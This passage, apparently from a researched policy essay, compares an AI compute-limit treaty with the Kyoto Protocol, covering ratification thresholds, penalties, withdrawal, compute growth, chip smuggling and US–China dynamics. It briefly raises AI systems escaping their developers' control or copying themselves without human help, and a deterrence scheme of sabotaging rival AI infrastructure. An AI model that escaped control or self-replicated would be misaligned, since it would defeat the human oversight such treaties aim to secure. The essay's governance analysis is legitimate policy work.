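| AI chips since 2022 | 72 | 10 | 28 | 90 |
| Bessent's figure for 2025 | 50 | not given | 50 | not given |
| Bessent's forecast for 2028 | 80 | 15 | 20 | 85 |
| Forecast for 2031 | 69 | 15 | 31 | 85 |

A state can block a treaty with a 55 per cent rule only if its share is more than 45 per cent. In 1997 the United States had 36.1 per cent of the relevant emissions, so the others could go ahead without it. On every estimate in the table, it would now be able to block an AI treaty with the same rule.

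Governments could lower the threshold, but based on 2025 supercomputer figures, the treaty could take effect without the United States only if the threshold were 25 per cent or less. Three-quarters of the world's AI computing power would then have no cap. Kyoto's coverage was about as narrow, since the countries under its caps produced 24 per cent of world emissions in 2010.

A 55 per cent rule would not protect the United States either. American ratification alone would meet it, so once enough small countries had joined, the treaty could bind American developers while China stayed out. The Senate objected to the same imbalance in 1997. On the 2025 figures, any threshold above 85 per cent would make China's ratification necessary. On Epoch's figures the threshold would have to be above 90 per cent, and smaller countries could then block the treaty too, because the United States and China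 together have only 82 per cent. Naming the states that must ratify would be simpler.

Negotiators would also have to agree on what to count. Kyoto's weights came from governments' own reports, while the AI shares are researchers' estimates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that a data centre's location does not determine who owns it or who can use it. The ownership figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Epoch AI, most AI computing power goes to uses outside the leading laboratories, so a country's share of chips is only a rough guide to its share of frontier AI. These problems probably do not affect the American veto, because counting by owner gives much the same answer. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

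### What could replace the deduction

Kyoto's main penalty took 1.3 tonnes from a country's next allowance for every tonne it emitted over its cap. This makes some sense for greenhouse gases, because emitting less later roughly makes up for emitting too much now. But an AI model trained above a limit still exists even if its developer trains less afterwards, and others may have copied it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) adds that if AI caused a catastrophe humanity could not recover from, there would be no chance to learn from the mistake. An AI treaty therefore needs ways to prevent violations or stop them quickly, which Kyoto's penalty did not provide.

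Reputation is the weakest replacement, and Finke's proposal relies mostly on it. It would matter more if states with and without advanced AI continued to gain from trading with each other. A government that expected AI to make it far richer and stronger than its partners would have less reason to care about its reputation. Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto also suggests that reputation does little to restrain a government whose supporters dislike the treaty.

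AI systems could enforce part of an agreement. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on the law of such agreements, proposes that states use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built to follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. An agent asked to help with a prohibited cyberattack, for example, would refuse. Such agents would make violations harder when a government attempts them, with no need for a later penalty. But the proposal covers only agents that states deploy, and most frontier AI training takes place in private companies. Other governments would also still need to monitor whether a state had quietly switched to agents without the restriction.

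Hatz describes a harsher proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". It adapts nuclear deterrence to AI. Each power could sabotage the others' AI infrastructure, so none would seek dominance through a superintelligent system. Its main advantage over the other replacements is that the threat could apply to a state that had refused every treaty. Its main weakness is that an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war, and a government might mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance.

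Withdrawal would also work differently. Canada left Kyoto sixteen days before its five-year emissions total was complete, so it left before it could breach its cap. A limit on each training run would close this loophole, because a developer would breach the limit as soon as a run exceeded it, and the state would remain responsible for that breach after withdrawing.

A long wait before leaving might keep members in, but it could also deter the United States, whose membership matters most. Kyoto's members had to wait three years before giving notice and another year before leaving. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so an American government that accepted similar terms could lose its whole lead if China stayed outside the treaty or secretly broke it. A long notice period would be acceptable only with inspections good enough to make that unlikely.

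### Eighty-six months

Kyoto took effect 86 months after governments adopted it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. At that rate, quarterly sales would be about 700 times higher after 86 months. Growth is unlikely to stay that fast for so long, since investment in AI is already approaching a trillion dollars a year. But the Paris Agreement took effect in less than 11 months, and even in that time quarterly sales would more than double.

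Better algorithms would weaken the limit in the meantime. If they kept cutting the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then after 86 months a cap of 10²⁴ operations would allow capabilities that now take about 2,600 times as many operations.

Governments would therefore have to apply an AI limit before the treaty formally took effect, as some did with Kyoto's second round of caps. An American president could restrict training by executive order while waiting for the Senate to approve the treaty, but a successor could cancel the order, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's reporting rule in 2025.

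The 1985 ozone convention committed governments only to cooperate on research and left the cuts for later. Finke thinks this order suited a problem that developed slowly and steadily, but would not suit AI. For AI, the limits would apply from the start, and members would decide later when to relax them.

Kyoto's caps also ended on a fixed date, so Japan, Russia and New Zealand could avoid a second round by declining to take part. Finke's proposed five-year agreement has a similar weakness, because it would end unless its members agreed on what came next, and one uncooperative member might be able to block that. A limit on the size of training runs would not stop developers from buying chips, and after five years at the present rate of growth, quarterly chip sales would be nearly 100 times higher. Developers could then use all the chips they had accumulated at once, much as a country could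 use surplus emission units it had banked.

A treaty could instead keep the limit in force until members agreed to change it. Kyoto's record favours this design, but Finke argues that governments may change their minds about AI more quickly than about other subjects and will want a plausible way out. Without one, they might refuse to join, or might join and then break the rules.

Finke also suggests limiting the abilities of AI systems, such as the ability to copy themselves without human help. This kind of limit would not loosen as algorithms improved, but nobody has yet defined these abilities in a way that developers could not get around.

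### Where AI differs from greenhouse gases

A limit on AI would involve far fewer companies than Kyoto did. Stanford University's annual *AI Index Report 2026* found that Nvidia accounted for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, made almost every leading AI chip. Negotiators could concentrate on a few hundred sites and a handful of suppliers, which would make their task more like limiting ozone-depleting chemicals. But this concentration also gives more power to the state that hosts those companies. Kyoto could survive without the United States because the other members' emissions were still worth limiting, whereas an AI cap without the United States would miss most of what it was meant to control.

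The harm from AI could also fall on the state that refuses the limit. Each country bears only part of the damage from its own emissions, and most of that damage comes later, but an AI system that escaped its developer's control or helped someone make a weapon could do its first damage at home. In the ten-state game from the earlier section, a state that cuts emissions loses 3.5 and gains only 1, so no state cuts on its own. If a state gained 4 from its own restraint, every state would restrain itself without a treaty. This difference favours cooperation if governments believe in the danger, but if they think the danger comes mainly from a rival's AI, they have a reason to race.

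The prize for being first pushes in the opposite direction. A country outside Kyoto gained some trade from its competitors' caps, but nobody expected it to dominate the world economy as a result. Bessent said of China that "if we get behind, nothing else matters". For a government that takes this view, refusing a limit becomes more attractive with each country that accepts one, because fewer rivals are left to beat. Smaller states have a milder version of this worry. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* says most are wary of regulating AI heavily for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. AI's promised benefits are also much more exciting than those of fossil fuels, which, as *Notes from the other existential risk* points out, nobody claimed would cure cancer.

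Verification is harder for AI than the small number of suppliers suggests. Christoph argues that computing power is easy to regulate because cloud companies already measure and bill for it. That is true of companies that want to be paid and have nothing to hide, but chips are also smuggled. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip) into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. One per cent of the median estimate, running at full speed, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about two days, so a secret programme would need only a small fraction of the computing power already smuggled.

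Inspectors can look for chips, but they also need to know what the chips are doing, and *Treaty-Following AI* warns that this kind of monitoring could expose a state's sensitive information. Kyoto's reviewers did not face this difficulty, because a country's fuel use reveals few military secrets. Even a perfectly enforced compute cap could miss a dangerous system, because smaller models are improving. The Stanford report says that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. This compares the size of the models, not the computing power used to train them, but it suggests that careful preparation of training data can partly replace scale.

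### If a leading state refuses

Countries that want a limit could go ahead without the refusing state and restrict its access to their markets or to chips. Nordhaus's simulations suggest even a modest trade penalty can change whether a country joins, and American companies would not want to lose the European market. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, sees potential for an "AI risk management bloc" of Britain and the EU, though it says neither can solve the problem alone.

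Chip restrictions may not bring a determined state into an agreement, even though almost all the leading chips come from one Taiwanese company. Taiwan is also unlikely to help enforce them against the United States. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that even after American regulators approved the sale of some advanced chips to Chinese companies, China's authorities did not let its AI companies buy them. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China is apparently willing to make large sacrifices to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. A coalition's restrictions could probably influence smaller countries once the United States and China had joined, but they are unlikely to force either of those two to join.

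The United States and China could also make a deal between themselves first. The two best estimates put their combined share of AI computing power between 82 and 90 per cent. If both accepted limits at the same time, the deal would answer the Senate's main objection to Kyoto. Unlike members of the large groups in Barrett's theory, each country would notice if the other left and could credibly respond by resuming its own development.

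However, the deal would freeze an unequal position. Hatz's review describes the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which countries would have handed control of nuclear technology to an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to preserve American dominance. They also argue that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that an AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean. China has reason to see a limit today as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. A two-state deal could still win over the United States if it refused limits because China was exempt, but not if it refused because it wanted to stay ahead.

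Voluntary commitments are the easiest for a reluctant government to accept. Under the Paris Agreement, they brought in China and India and let an American president join without a Senate vote. For AI, governments might agree to report large training runs and the results of safety tests, which would give later negotiators figures to work with. However, voluntary terms do not guarantee participation. Perlo notes that the United States and Britain declined to sign even the vague declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Christoph adds that hundreds of companies have signed voluntary safety commitments but still largely decide for themselves how much to spend on safety. Pledges are therefore more useful for gathering information than for slowing AI development.

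Finally, governments could wait. Experts still disagree about the danger. Perlo contrasts the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sees AI as a possible threat to human existence, with Yann LeCun, who called such claims "complete B.S." A treaty written now might limit the wrong thing, and a country that refuses to join can reverse its decision after a change of government, as Australia did. Hatz also cites research on 1944 to 1951, when the atomic bomb led governments to take seriously proposals that would normally have seemed extreme.

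But those proposals failed, and the opportunity passed within a few years. Waiting also makes a limit harder to design, because new computing capacity more than doubles each year and the number of developers may grow. Preparing a draft in advance, as Perlo suggests, would reduce these problems. At Copenhagen, though, governments had five complete drafts and still disagreed about whether they wanted a new treaty, so a draft alone would not be enough.
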